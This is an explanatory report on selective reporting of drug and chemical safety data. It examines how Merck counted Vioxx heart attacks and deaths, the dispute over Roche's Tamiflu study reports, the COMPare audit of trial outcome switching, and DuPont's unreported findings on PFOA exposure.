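The most sympathetic case was REEACT, a trial of computerized therapy for depression. *Final response from the authors on the integrity of outcome reporting* says that a full public report on the trial had a chapter on changes to the protocol, so the researchers had evidently not hidden anything. COMPare answered that the changes also belonged in the journal article, which is what most doctors read. The authors conceded that by the rules they had not been "entirely transparent", and the BMJ printed a correction.

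It was the only one of the 58 trials to have its outcomes corrected, although eight teams admitted a specific discrepancy. In April 2016, Annals began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication with their articles, which the journal said it had planned before COMPare complained.

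## What did Merck know about Vioxx, and whom did it tell?

Vioxx is the best-documented case of a company underreporting harms, because patients sued Merck and their lawyers obtained its internal files. Outsiders can use those files to compare what Merck's staff calculated with what the company told the FDA and what doctors could read.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks only COX-2, so Merck expected it to be gentler on the stomach. But blocking COX-1 also makes blood less likely to clot, which is how aspirin helps prevent heart attacks, and Vioxx lacked that effect.

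### The three missing heart attacks

Merck tested the stomach claim in a trial called VIGOR, which began in January 1999 and enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took naproxen and half took Vioxx at 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Vioxx cut serious stomach problems by about half, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

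The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial in November 2000 with only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The count of heart events had stopped on February 10, about a month before the count of stomach events, and the other three heart attacks came after that cut-off. A Merck memorandum dated July 5, 2000, included all 20.

The memorandum came out in a lawsuit in November 2005. The next month the journal's editors published a formal warning, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). They reported that at least two of the article's authors had known of the extra heart attacks 4½ months before publication, and before either of two rounds of revision. They also found that some of the data on heart problems had been deleted from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted. Curfman blamed a Merck editor for the deletion, according to HealthDay's *New England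 Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*.

The omission had little effect on the overall result. Including the three omitted heart attacks raised the count on Vioxx from 17 to 20, and the risk from 4.25 to 5 times the risk on naproxen. The uncounted weeks made up about 14 percent of patients' time on Vioxx and included 15 percent of their heart attacks, so the extra cases occurred at about the same rate as the others.

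Leaving out three heart attacks had more effect on the article's conclusion about which patients were at risk. Eight of the 17 reported heart attacks on Vioxx were in the small group of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history, which the trial did not allow. Among the other patients, there were 9 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, and the authors concluded that the two groups faced different risks. All three missing heart attacks were in the lower-risk group, making the count 12 to 4. Neither comparison was statistically significant, so even the original figures gave lower-risk patients little reassurance.

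The article was also easy to misread. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the article gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. It reported a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen, where the usual form would have been a relative risk of roughly 5 for Vioxx.

Merck has a reasonable defense. A cut-off date fixed in advance stops a company from ending the count at a convenient moment. In a statement in Manufacturing Chemist's *Vioxx study questioned by medical journal*, Merck said it had told the FDA about the extra heart attacks in 2000 and presented them at a public meeting of the agency's advisers in February 2001. Its press release for that meeting gave the full heart attack rate, 0.5 percent, according to a news article reposted by the law firm Beasley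 Allen. Merck (2006) said it "stands firmly behind" the article, and both the Merck authors and the outside authors defended their analysis.

The journal was also slow to act. Its editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA posted the data, but they assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. James Wright, a researcher who pointed out the discrepancy in print in 2002, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that the editors should have reacted at once. Five law firms in the Vioxx litigation had retained him as an expert. The New England Journal had sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

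The cut-off defense does not explain why benefits were counted for a month longer than harms. A cut-off also governs the main analysis, but the article could still have mentioned later events in a sentence. Journal articles are routinely updated before publication, as Curfman told the Honolulu Advertiser. Merck's outside co-authors could not have added the later events themselves. One of them, Thomas Schnitzer, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that they learned of them only six months after publication.

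### Was naproxen protecting the heart?

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them by acting on the blood much as aspirin does.

The idea was plausible, but the effect it required was suspiciously large. For naproxen alone to explain 20 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen, it would have to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, while aspirin typically prevents a quarter to a third. With so few heart attacks, though, the true figure was very uncertain, and the data were compatible with a risk only 1.7 times as high on Vioxx, which would require naproxen to prevent about 40 percent. An FDA reviewer, Shari Targum, noted in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory.

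Merck's better evidence came from its other trials. In *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a dossier for the agency's advisers, the company pooled heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular disease across its studies. The risk on Vioxx was 1.14 times that on placebo, 0.93 times that on painkillers other than naproxen, and 1.61 times that on naproxen. Only the naproxen comparison stood out, as one would expect if naproxen protected the heart. But the placebo comparison's margin of error ran from 0.77 to 1.68, so it could not rule out a serious danger.

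A large trial against placebo in patients at risk of heart disease could have settled the question. The FDA's advisers discussed the competing explanations at the February 2001 meeting but, by Berman's account, did not press for any particular new study. One of Berman's arguments against the naproxen theory is that heart attacks among patients taking naproxen also rose during the year. This argument fails because the graph in question shows a running total, which cannot fall.

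Merck was less cautious in public than its evidence warranted. In May 2001 it issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx", which the FDA later criticized in a warning letter.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Much of Merck's placebo evidence came from two trials that tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Protocol 091 followed 692 patients with the disease for a year. Protocol 078 enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with milder memory problems and ran for up to four years. Vioxx did not help in either trial. In the longer one, people on Vioxx were 46 percent more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

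The trials did support Merck on heart attacks and strokes, but more patients died on Vioxx than on placebo. In the final data, 42 patients on Vioxx and 48 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a clot.

In an intention-to-treat analysis dated April 8, 2001, which included patients who had stopped taking the drug, the Merck statistician counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those assigned to placebo. At any given time, a patient assigned to Vioxx was about three times as likely to die as one assigned to placebo. The difference was statistically significant in each trial and in both combined.

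In its July safety update to the FDA, Merck reported 29 deaths against 17 and concluded that they did not point to "a specific increased risk". The figures below, from documents that Psaty and Kronmal collected, show how the counts changed.

| Trial | Merck's internal count, April 2001 (Vioxx v. placebo) | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001 (Vioxx v. placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol 091 | 13 v. 3, during the one-year trial and 14 days afterwards | 14 v. 8, during the one-year trial and three months afterwards |
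| Protocol 078 | 21 v. 9, during all follow-up so far | 15 v. 9, while taking the drug and for 14 days after stopping |
| Total | 34 v. 12 | 29 v. 17 |

For protocol 078, Merck switched to an on-treatment analysis, which counts only events that occur while patients are taking the drug or shortly afterwards. This removed six deaths on Vioxx and none on placebo. For protocol 091, Merck counted deaths over a longer period than its statistician had, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Both choices made Vioxx look safer. The window differed between the trials but was the same for both groups within each. Some news summaries got this wrong. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*, for example, reported that Merck used a short window for patients on Vioxx and a long one for those on placebo.

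The total is 46 deaths under both sets of rules. The groups were almost the same size, so if Vioxx had no effect, each death was about equally likely to be in either one. The probability of 34 or more deaths in the Vioxx group would then be about 1 in 1,200, and the probability of 29 or more would be about 1 in 19. The internal count was therefore strong evidence of harm, while the count in the submission could plausibly be due to chance.

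### Was on-treatment counting a fair choice?

On-treatment analysis is a normal way to study side effects. If a drug causes bleeding only while people take it, counting the months after they stop dilutes the effect with bleeding that has other causes. Psaty and Kronmal accept that on-treatment analysis can be better at detecting this kind of harm. The method works badly if the harm outlasts the treatment, or if the drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it before they die.

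Merck could also point to real problems with the data on deaths after treatment. In its 2005 dossier, the company reported that it had post-treatment follow-up for fewer than half of the patients in protocol 078, and that it had followed those on Vioxx for longer, a median of 29 weeks compared with 20. Slightly more of the patients followed had taken Vioxx, and these differences alone could produce about 1.7 times as many deaths in that group. There were actually 17 deaths on Vioxx and 5 in the comparison group, but 11 of the 17 came more than 48 weeks after the patients stopped treatment, when it is harder to blame the drug.

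According to Psaty and Kronmal, the safety analysis plan for the Alzheimer's trials was based on intention-to-treat, unlike the plans for many other Merck trials. Merck therefore could not defend the on-treatment count it sent the FDA by saying that it had followed its plan.

Merck's on-treatment analysis eventually showed a higher risk of death too. For a meeting on November 6, 2001, staff prepared slides that combined the two trials with a third, which Merck had stopped early. Patients on Vioxx were 2.43 times as likely to die in the on-treatment analysis and 2.56 times as likely in the intention-to-treat analysis. Both results were statistically significant.

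### The FDA's question

The FDA saw a problem even in the figures it had. On December 5, 2001, it asked Merck whether the safety board and the ethics committees overseeing the trials knew about the excess deaths in protocol 091, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing protocol 078, which was still running.

Merck put the difference down to chance. It told the agency that protocol 078 had no safety board, and that the company had not given the data to the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. The staff monitoring the trial did not know which patients were on Vioxx, and Merck did not want to break the blind.

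Withholding early results from the doctors running a trial is reasonable because it protects the blind, but an independent safety board usually reviews the unblinded data and can stop the trial if necessary. Without one, Merck had to decide whether to continue. It had seen its statisticians' analysis and had not sent it to the FDA.

Protocol 078 continued for about two years after the April 2001 analysis. Merck extended the trial in 2002 and asked the participants to renew their consent. During the additional follow-up, another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died.

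Merck responded in 2008 that it had given the FDA "complete mortality data" from the Alzheimer's trials. This was true, but it did not send the intention-to-treat data until 2003, and then without detailed analysis or comment. The FDA had partial figures earlier. KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx* describes preliminary data from March 2002 with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 15 on placebo. Lourdes Villalba, an FDA scientist, found no single pattern in the deaths except that more patients on Vioxx had fatal cardiovascular events. So the agency knew that nearly twice as many patients had died on Vioxx as on placebo, and it still allowed the trial and the sales to continue. Merck's delay does not fully explain that decision, though the FDA would have found a ratio of nearly three to one in 2001 harder to accept.

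Doctors learned less, and they learned it later. The 2002 Vioxx label mentioned eight deaths from clots on Vioxx and three on placebo in the Alzheimer's trials, but these were a small part of the total. The 2004 article on protocol 091 reported nine "non-drug related" deaths on Vioxx and two on placebo. The article on protocol 078 appeared in 2005, after Merck had stopped selling the drug. It reported 24 deaths on Vioxx and 15 on placebo during treatment, and 17 and 5 afterwards, but did not test either difference statistically. Both articles described Vioxx as well tolerated. Eight of the 2005 article's 11 authors were Merck employees.

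### Can a plaintiffs' expert be trusted?

Merck dismissed Psaty and Kronmal's paper as the work of consultants hired by trial lawyers, which was true only of Kronmal. Lawyers for people suing Merck paid him as an expert from 2005 to 2007, and he was still involved in some cases when the paper appeared in 2008. Psaty had taken no part in the litigation, although he had testified about Vioxx at a Senate hearing. Psaty and Kronmal used only documents that had become public, and the lawyers' only help with the paper was to confirm that the documents were public.

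Kronmal's reanalysis of the complete data found 57 deaths on Vioxx and 29 on placebo, and the figures in Merck's own dossier add up to the same totals. For Vioxx, Merck listed 36 deaths during treatment, plus 4 and 17 after treatment in the two trials. For placebo, it listed 19 during treatment, 2 and 5 after treatment, and 3 in an extra phase of protocol 091.

Whether Vioxx caused the deaths is more open to argument. Merck reported that the patients died of a wide range of causes, as expected among elderly people, with no pattern to suggest that the drug was responsible. Kronmal sorted the deaths by cause and found 21 from heart disease on Vioxx and 6 on placebo, but almost equal numbers from cancer. This looks like a pattern, though his heart disease category was broader than the clot-related deaths Merck counted. Gurkirpal Singh, a drug safety researcher at Stanford, suggested to reporters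 that Vioxx had killed some patients by raising blood pressure and causing heart failure. That could explain why deaths rose in the Alzheimer's trials while heart attacks and strokes did not.

### The withdrawal

The APPROVe trial, which ended Vioxx sales, tested whether the drug could prevent colon polyps in about 2,600 patients. In September 2004 the data showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx as on placebo. Because the comparison was with placebo, Merck could not attribute the difference to naproxen. It withdrew the drug on September 30. Merck had been selling about $2.5 billion worth of Vioxx a year.

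APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies that rate by the drug's 80 million users to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because patients in APPROVe were supposed to take Vioxx for three years, while many ordinary users took it for much less time.

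There was also a dispute over how soon the danger began. The journal article on APPROVe reported that the risks in the two groups diverged only after 18 months, which would have helped Merck against plaintiffs who had taken the drug for a shorter time. In 2006 the New England Journal published a correction because the article had reported a statistical test that used ordinary time, although its methods section specified the logarithm of time. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data did not show that a shorter course was safe.

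### What the lawsuits brought out

Soon after the withdrawal, Merck's board commissioned its own investigation, led by John Martin, a former federal judge. His team of 14 lawyers had access to employees and millions of pages of documents, and billed Merck about $22 million for 20 months of work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2007). The 1,700-page report concluded that "management acted with integrity", according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). It also criticized "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the risks, as FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, But Slams "Poor Judgment"* reported.

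The Martin report deserves some weight, because few outsiders have seen as much of the evidence. But Merck paid for it, and Martin's firm was acting as the board's lawyers. Outsiders also can't check the interviews, because the court ruled that the firm's notes were confidential legal work. The report's conclusion answers a narrower question than the one the FDA and doctors had. In the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, William Bowen, who led the board's committee, said the board mainly wanted to know whether senior people had "knowingly" put patients at risk. Managers could believe that Vioxx was safe and still send the FDA the more favorable count.

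By September 2006 Merck faced more than 14,200 lawsuits, and had won four trials and lost four. It later set aside $4.85 billion to settle claims by American patients, in addition to $970 million for legal costs. The pretrial exchange of documents exposed the selective reporting. Lawyers obtained the July 2000 memorandum on the heart attacks by subpoena, and the April 2001 analysis of deaths became an exhibit in a New Jersey trial.

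Lawsuits are a poor substitute for full reporting. They began in large numbers only after Vioxx had harmed many people, and the lawyers on each side chose which documents to show the jury. But it is unclear what else would have exposed the two counts of deaths. Doctors could have learned from a public registry that the Alzheimer's trials existed, but not how Merck had counted the deaths in them.

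## Why were the full Tamiflu reports withheld, and what did they show?

Outsiders learned how Merck had counted the deaths on Vioxx only because patients sued. For the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a group of researchers first requested the data from its maker, Roche, in 2009. They did not get the full clinical study reports until 2013, after governments had spent billions of dollars stockpiling the drug for a pandemic.

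Tamiflu blocks an enzyme that the influenza virus needs to escape from an infected cell. The FDA approved it in October 1999 for uncomplicated flu in adults. Nobody in the dispute denies that it shortens the illness a little, but they disagree about whether it also prevents pneumonia and keeps people out of the hospital, which would matter far more in a pandemic.

### Where the claim came from

The main evidence was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (Kaiser, Wat and colleagues, 2003) combined ten placebo-controlled trials with 3,564 patients. Among those with confirmed influenza, 4.6 percent on Tamiflu developed a chest complication that led to antibiotics, compared with 10.3 percent on placebo. Nine of 1,350 patients on Tamiflu were hospitalized, compared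 with 18 of 1,063 on placebo, a reduction of 59 percent. Three more admissions in the Tamiflu group would have made this difference statistically non-significant.

The FDA had reached a different conclusion from largely the same trials. As Doshi and colleagues describe, it required the label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and in April 2000 it sent Roche a letter citing the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. The letter objected to a claim that the drug cut secondary complications by 45 percent, according to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) in a later lawsuit against Roche. European and Australian labels, however, credited the drug with reducing complications.

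Health officials mostly accepted the favorable version of the evidence. According to the complaint in the same lawsuit, the US government's 2005 pandemic plan cited the Kaiser paper to support the claim that Tamiflu would cut hospital admissions by at least half. By the time the H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic began in 2009, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug.

The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, had also repeated the claim. In July 2009, the Japanese pediatrician Keiji Hayashi wrote to point out that Cochrane had relied on the Kaiser paper without analyzing the data itself (quoted in Cohen 2009, *Complications*). Four of the paper's six authors were Roche employees and a fifth was a paid consultant. Only two of the ten trials had appeared as full journal articles. By Hayashi's calculation, the odds of a complication in those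 two were 1.81 times as high on placebo as on Tamiflu, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other eight, which doctors could not read, the odds were 4.37 times as high, so those trials accounted for most of the apparent benefit.

### Roche's changing reasons

The Cochrane team, led by the physician Tom Jefferson, was already updating its review for the British and Australian governments. It asked Kaiser, the researchers who had published two of the trials, and then Roche for data, but got none. It therefore left out the eight unpublished trials and concluded in December 2009 that nobody could tell whether Tamiflu reduced complications. *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (Doshi, 2009) describes these events in the BMJ, a British medical journal that had investigated the drug jointly with Channel 4 News. On December 8, Roche promised in the same journal to release "full study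 reports" on the ten trials within days.

Roche sent the reviewers about 3,200 pages, but these were incomplete. *Ensuring safe and effective drugs* (Jefferson, Doshi and colleagues, 2011) reports that the reviewers had the first module of each of seven reports, and that each report probably had four or five modules. The protocols, analysis plans and detailed histories of patients who had been harmed were missing. When the reviewers asked for the rest, Roche refused and gave a series of reasons, which Doshi and colleagues later published with their replies.

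| Date | Roche's reason | Reviewers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Another independent group was starting a similar analysis, and the request might conflict with it. | Roche could give the same reports to both groups. |
| December 2009 | The reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement. | The agreement would have kept all the data secret, and even its own existence. |
| August 2010 | Roche had released as much as patient confidentiality and intellectual property allowed. | Roche could remove patients' identities, and neither concern seemed to apply to protocols. |
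| August 2010 | Some reviewers lacked independence, and they copied journalists into their emails. | Roche gave no specifics when asked, and the press had a legitimate interest in a global public health drug. |
| April 2011 | The reviewers had all the detail they needed, and examining the rest was a job for regulators. | They still lacked what Roche had promised, and independent researchers also weigh benefits against risks. |
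| January 2012 | Roche had made the full data available to regulators. | The European regulator did not have full reports on at least 15 trials. |

Some of these concerns were reasonable, since case histories can identify patients and Roche had grounds to wonder whether the reviewers had already made up their minds. *The missing data that cost $20bn*, a BMJ commentary by Abbasi, describes Jefferson moving from trust in companies to "deep scepticism". The usual protection against a biased reanalysis is for the analysts to publish their plan first. Roche asked for this in August 2010, and the reviewers agreed that the request was fair. They sent Roche their peer-reviewed protocol that December, but Roche still withheld the full reports.

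Roche's motive for withholding the full reports remains unclear. Companies and regulators had long treated clinical study reports as confidential, and Roche said it had already released more than companies usually did. That custom may explain much of the decision, but it does not explain why Roche publicly promised the full reports and then withheld them.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lacked the 15 reports, apparently because it had never expressly asked for them. This gap weakens the argument that outsiders could leave the details to officials. The reviewers also found that Roche had never published its largest late-stage treatment trial, M76001, and that regulators' documents hardly mentioned it. Roche's own list of 101 trials omitted a large one that its Shanghai office had run.

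In 2011 the EMA released what it had, tens of thousands of pages, in response to a freedom of information request. Roche handed over its reports in 2013, after a BMJ campaign of nearly four years. The dispute added to the pressure behind the EMA's later policy of publishing clinical reports and behind AllTrials, a campaign for companies to register and report every trial.

### What the reports showed

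The first, incomplete batch of reports included the serious adverse events missing from the journal articles. The two published trials had recorded ten such events in nine patients, and the investigators had classed three as possibly related to Tamiflu. One article did not mention serious events, and the other stated that there were none related to the drug. Ten events are far too few to show that Tamiflu is dangerous, but the second article was wrong about what the trials had recorded.

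The full review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), followed in April 2014. It drew on 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza (zanamivir). The reviewers made all 107 reports public, so others could check their conclusions. Their main analysis covered 46 trials, 20 of which tested Tamiflu in a total of 9,623 people.

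Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours on average, from 7 days to 6.3. Otherwise healthy children recovered 29 hours sooner, while children with asthma got no clear benefit. The table gives the review's other main results for Tamiflu. The last column shows how many people would have to take the drug for one to be helped or harmed.

| Use | Outcome | Compared with placebo | People per case |
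|---|---|---|---|
| Treating adults | Hospital admission | No significant difference | n/a |
| Treating adults | Pneumonia, unverified | 1.0 points lower | 100 |
| Treating adults | Nausea | 3.7 points higher | 28 |
| Treating adults | Vomiting | 4.6 points higher | 22 |
| Treating children | Vomiting | 5.3 points higher | 19 |
| Preventing flu | Flu with symptoms | 3.1 points lower | 33 |
| Preventing flu | Headache | 3.2 points higher | 32 |
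| Preventing flu | Psychiatric events | 1.1 points higher | 94 |

The pneumonia result shows why the reviewers wanted the full reports. None of the trials had defined pneumonia, and none of the Tamiflu treatment trials reported the drug's effect on pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Investigators mostly recorded what patients told them. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the benefit was not significant. Random diagnostic mistakes in both groups tend to hide a real effect, but vague diagnosis can favor a drug if patients or doctors can guess who is taking it. In 11 of the Tamiflu trials, the placebo did not look identical to the drug.

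The review found a difference in hospital admissions of 0.15 percentage points, with a margin of error of a little under one point either way. This is compatible with the Kaiser paper, whose results show a reduction of about 0.6 points when averaged over everyone in the ten trials, including patients who turned out not to have influenza. The trials were too small to settle the question. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors*, an overview by other researchers, found that none of the trials was designed to measure admissions or deaths. It also judged the companies' own meta-analyses to be of limited quality.

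The review's authors wrote that the trials "do not settle the question" of complications. Heneghan, one of them, went further in *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*, writing that the drugs "do not reduce the important outcomes such as pneumonia and hospitalisations". That is a stronger claim than the review's evidence supports. The reports revealed an unproven benefit and some unpublished harms, but not a hidden excess of deaths like the one in Merck's Alzheimer's trials.

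### Which patients should count?

Roche called the Cochrane analysis flawed and published a 69-page response. The most substantial challenge came in 2015, when Joanna Dobson and colleagues published a meta-analysis of individual patient data in *The Lancet*. Roche paid for the meta-analysis through an unrestricted grant, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a paper that supports using the drug. A commentary in *The Lancet* called the work independent, and the Cochrane reviewers objected.

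In their intention-to-treat analysis, which counted the same people as Cochrane's, Dobson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 17.8 hours, close to Cochrane's 16.8. They also found more nausea and vomiting with Tamiflu. Unlike Cochrane, they emphasized patients with confirmed influenza. In that group, 2 Minute Medicine reports, symptoms ended 25.2 hours sooner, complications requiring antibiotics were 44 percent less common, and hospital admissions were 63 percent less common.

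There is a good case for counting only infected patients, because an antiviral cannot help someone whose fever has another cause, and including those people dilutes the drug's measured effect. The Kaiser paper found no benefit in patients without confirmed influenza. In that group, 1.9 percent of those given Tamiflu and 1.7 percent of those given placebo were hospitalized.

There are two objections to analyzing only infected patients. First, doctors often prescribe Tamiflu before they know whether a patient has influenza, and about a third of the patients in Kaiser's trials did not have it, so the average over all patients is closer to what a doctor can expect. Second, Tamiflu may affect who counts as infected. A fourfold rise in antibodies is a standard sign of recent influenza, and the Cochrane reviewers found that such a rise was about 8 percent less likely on the drug than on placebo.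 A trial that uses antibodies to confirm infection will therefore miss some infected patients on Tamiflu, and the two "infected" groups will no longer be strictly comparable. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result.

Later analyses of infected patients reused many of the same company trials, so they were not independent confirmation either. For example, *Recent Advances in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Influenza Pneumonia* cites a meta-analysis by Hernán and colleagues that found 37 percent fewer chest complications on Tamiflu. Most of the 11 trials in that meta-analysis had also been in the Kaiser paper.

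### Treating severe flu

Tamiflu's defenders also argued that the trials had studied the wrong patients. Most participants were fairly healthy and had mild illness, so the trials provide little evidence about people in intensive care. The evidence for those patients came mainly from hospital records. Fierce Pharma describes a Roche-funded analysis of 29,234 people hospitalized during the H1N1 pandemic, in which patients who took Tamiflu or a similar drug were 19 percent less likely to die.

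Records like these are prone to immortal time bias. If a hospital starts Tamiflu on a patient's third day, anyone who dies on the first or second day counts as untreated, while everyone in the treated group has survived until the third. The drug would then appear to save lives even if it did nothing. Mark Jones, one of the Cochrane reviewers, made this criticism of the hospital studies, and in 2016 the Cochrane team reported no effect on deaths from H1N1. A randomized trial during the pandemic could have answered the question, but nobody ran one that was large enough.

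Public health agencies largely kept their advice on Tamiflu. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reaffirmed its recommendation on the day the Cochrane review appeared. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence decided that the review was unlikely to change its guidance, and in 2017 a European expert panel found clear evidence in favor of the drug. The World Health Organization (WHO) was less convinced, and that year it moved Tamiflu from the core to the complementary part of its list of essential medicines.

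More recent evidence is still mixed. *Rate of use and effectiveness of oseltamivir in the treatment of influenza*, a review of patients with heart or lung disease, found about half as many hospital admissions among those who took Tamiflu, but it included observational studies as well as trials. In 2023, Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 randomized trials with 6,295 infected outpatients and found no statistically significant reduction in admissions, even among older and higher-risk patients. Their analysis is stronger evidence against the original claim than the 2014 review because it counts only infected patients, as Tamiflu's defenders had wanted.

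In its 2024 guidelines, the WHO suggests Tamiflu for severe influenza, though it acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and advises against it for milder cases. The CDC has continued to recommend prompt treatment for people hospitalized with influenza, severely ill or at high risk of complications.

### The stockpile lawsuit

In November 2014, seven months after the Cochrane review appeared, Jefferson sued Roche on behalf of the US government under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring such a case and keep part of any money recovered. He alleged that Roche had used misleading articles to persuade officials to stockpile Tamiflu, and that it had never given the FDA the results of one of the ten trials in the Kaiser paper. When he wrote about Tamiflu after that, he had a financial interest in the argument that Roche had oversold it.

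The government declined to join the case. In September 2020 a federal judge allowed it to proceed, but at that stage the court had to accept Jefferson's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that Roche had done anything wrong. Roche told Becker's Hospital Review that it had "complete confidence in the safety and efficacy of Tamiflu".

In 2022 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the government "got what it paid for" (Wilson 2022, *Feds Want Whistleblower's $1.4B Tamiflu FCA Suit Tossed*). According to *In Fraudulent Inducement Qui Tam, DOJ Once Again Invokes Dismissal Authority*, an account by the law firm Sidley, the department said officials would have chosen Tamiflu even without the Kaiser paper because other data supported it. It also said the CDC had known of the criticisms since at least 2009 and rejected them. This seriously weakens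 a fraud claim, because it is hard to argue that Roche deceived a buyer who denies being deceived, although the health agencies were also defending their own purchase.

The judge paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in another case about the government's power to end such suits. In June 2023 the Court upheld that power. The next month Jefferson asked to drop his case and Roche agreed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit* (2023). No court decided whether Roche had misled the government.

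## Do companies tell regulators about the risks they find?

Roche withheld the full Tamiflu reports from outside researchers, but drug regulators knew about most of the trials and could have demanded the reports. Regulators of industrial chemicals usually have no list of a company's studies to check. They learn about a danger when the company reports it or when somebody else finds the documents. In the United States, the duty to report comes from Section 8(e) of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act.

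### The 30-day rule

Section 8(e) requires any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately inform" the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company doesn't have to report information it knows the agency already has. The EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days. Before 2003 it allowed 15 working days.

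To decide whether a risk is substantial, the EPA considers how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For the most serious effects on human health, the EPA gives little weight to likelihood, and it is enough that the chemical is on the market. Other effects count only if there is also potential for significant exposure. The evidence "need not be complete or definitive", according to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, and preliminary results or a draft report may be enough.

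EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the agency's latest statement on the reporting rule, explains that companies must report the risk information they have or know about but need not search for more. A company that never tests its chemical will therefore seldom have anything to report. Nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, which can afford toxicity tests.

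Fines accumulate daily, at a maximum of $25,000 a day until January 1997 and then $27,500. The EPA's penalty policy reserves the full daily rate for failures that directly disrupt the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk. For lesser failures, it generally divides the daily rate by 30.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951, DuPont used a synthetic, detergent-like chemical called PFOA to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The EPA estimated that the human body takes more than four years to eliminate half of the PFOA it absorbs.

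In March 1981, the chemical company 3M sent the EPA a Section 8(e) notice about the family of chemicals that includes PFOA, and a week later it told DuPont. The titles and dates of exhibits from the EPA's later case against DuPont (EPA, 2016) show that by mid-April, DuPont's medical staff had written a 19-page proposal to study pregnancies among Washington Works employees, and the company was planning blood tests.

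By June 15, 1981, DuPont had results showing that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies, according to the EPA's memorandum on the eventual settlement (posted online as EPA 2013). The results were the first direct evidence that the chemical crosses the human placenta. DuPont did not report them to the EPA, even when one of its scientists wrote to the agency in March 1982 about PFOA crossing the placenta in rats.

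DuPont was also testing drinking water near the plant by 1984. In June 1991, it set a guideline of 1 part per billion (ppb) for PFOA in the public's drinking water, although it says the figure was provisional until the following February. On June 23, it found PFOA in a new well 2.7 miles from the plant. Three days later, by the EPA's account, the company began reviewing its results since 1984 to decide whether to report them. One sample had contained 3.9 ppb. DuPont concluded that it did not need to report them, and it did not report further samples above 1 ppb that November either.

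In May 1997, the EPA, which was overseeing cleanup at the plant under a hazardous-waste permit, told DuPont to provide "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later without mentioning the 1981 results.

### The lawsuit that exposed the documents

People living near the plant sued DuPont over PFOA in their drinking water, and their lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's internal documents. He sent copies to the EPA on March 6, 2001. The following year, the EPA and DuPont agreed to an emergency order under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

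The agency took longer to act on the failure to report. In April 2003, the Environmental Working Group (EWG), a campaign group, asked the EPA to investigate, and in May the agency asked DuPont for an explanation. In July, Bilott sent a follow-up letter about the pregnancy study and the water tests (ToxicDocs, 2003). The agency filed its complaint on July 8, 2004, more than three years after Bilott first sent the documents (EPA, 2004). DuPont denied the charges and said it had fully complied with the reporting rules, according to FloorDaily's *EPA Says DuPont Violated Reporting Rules*.

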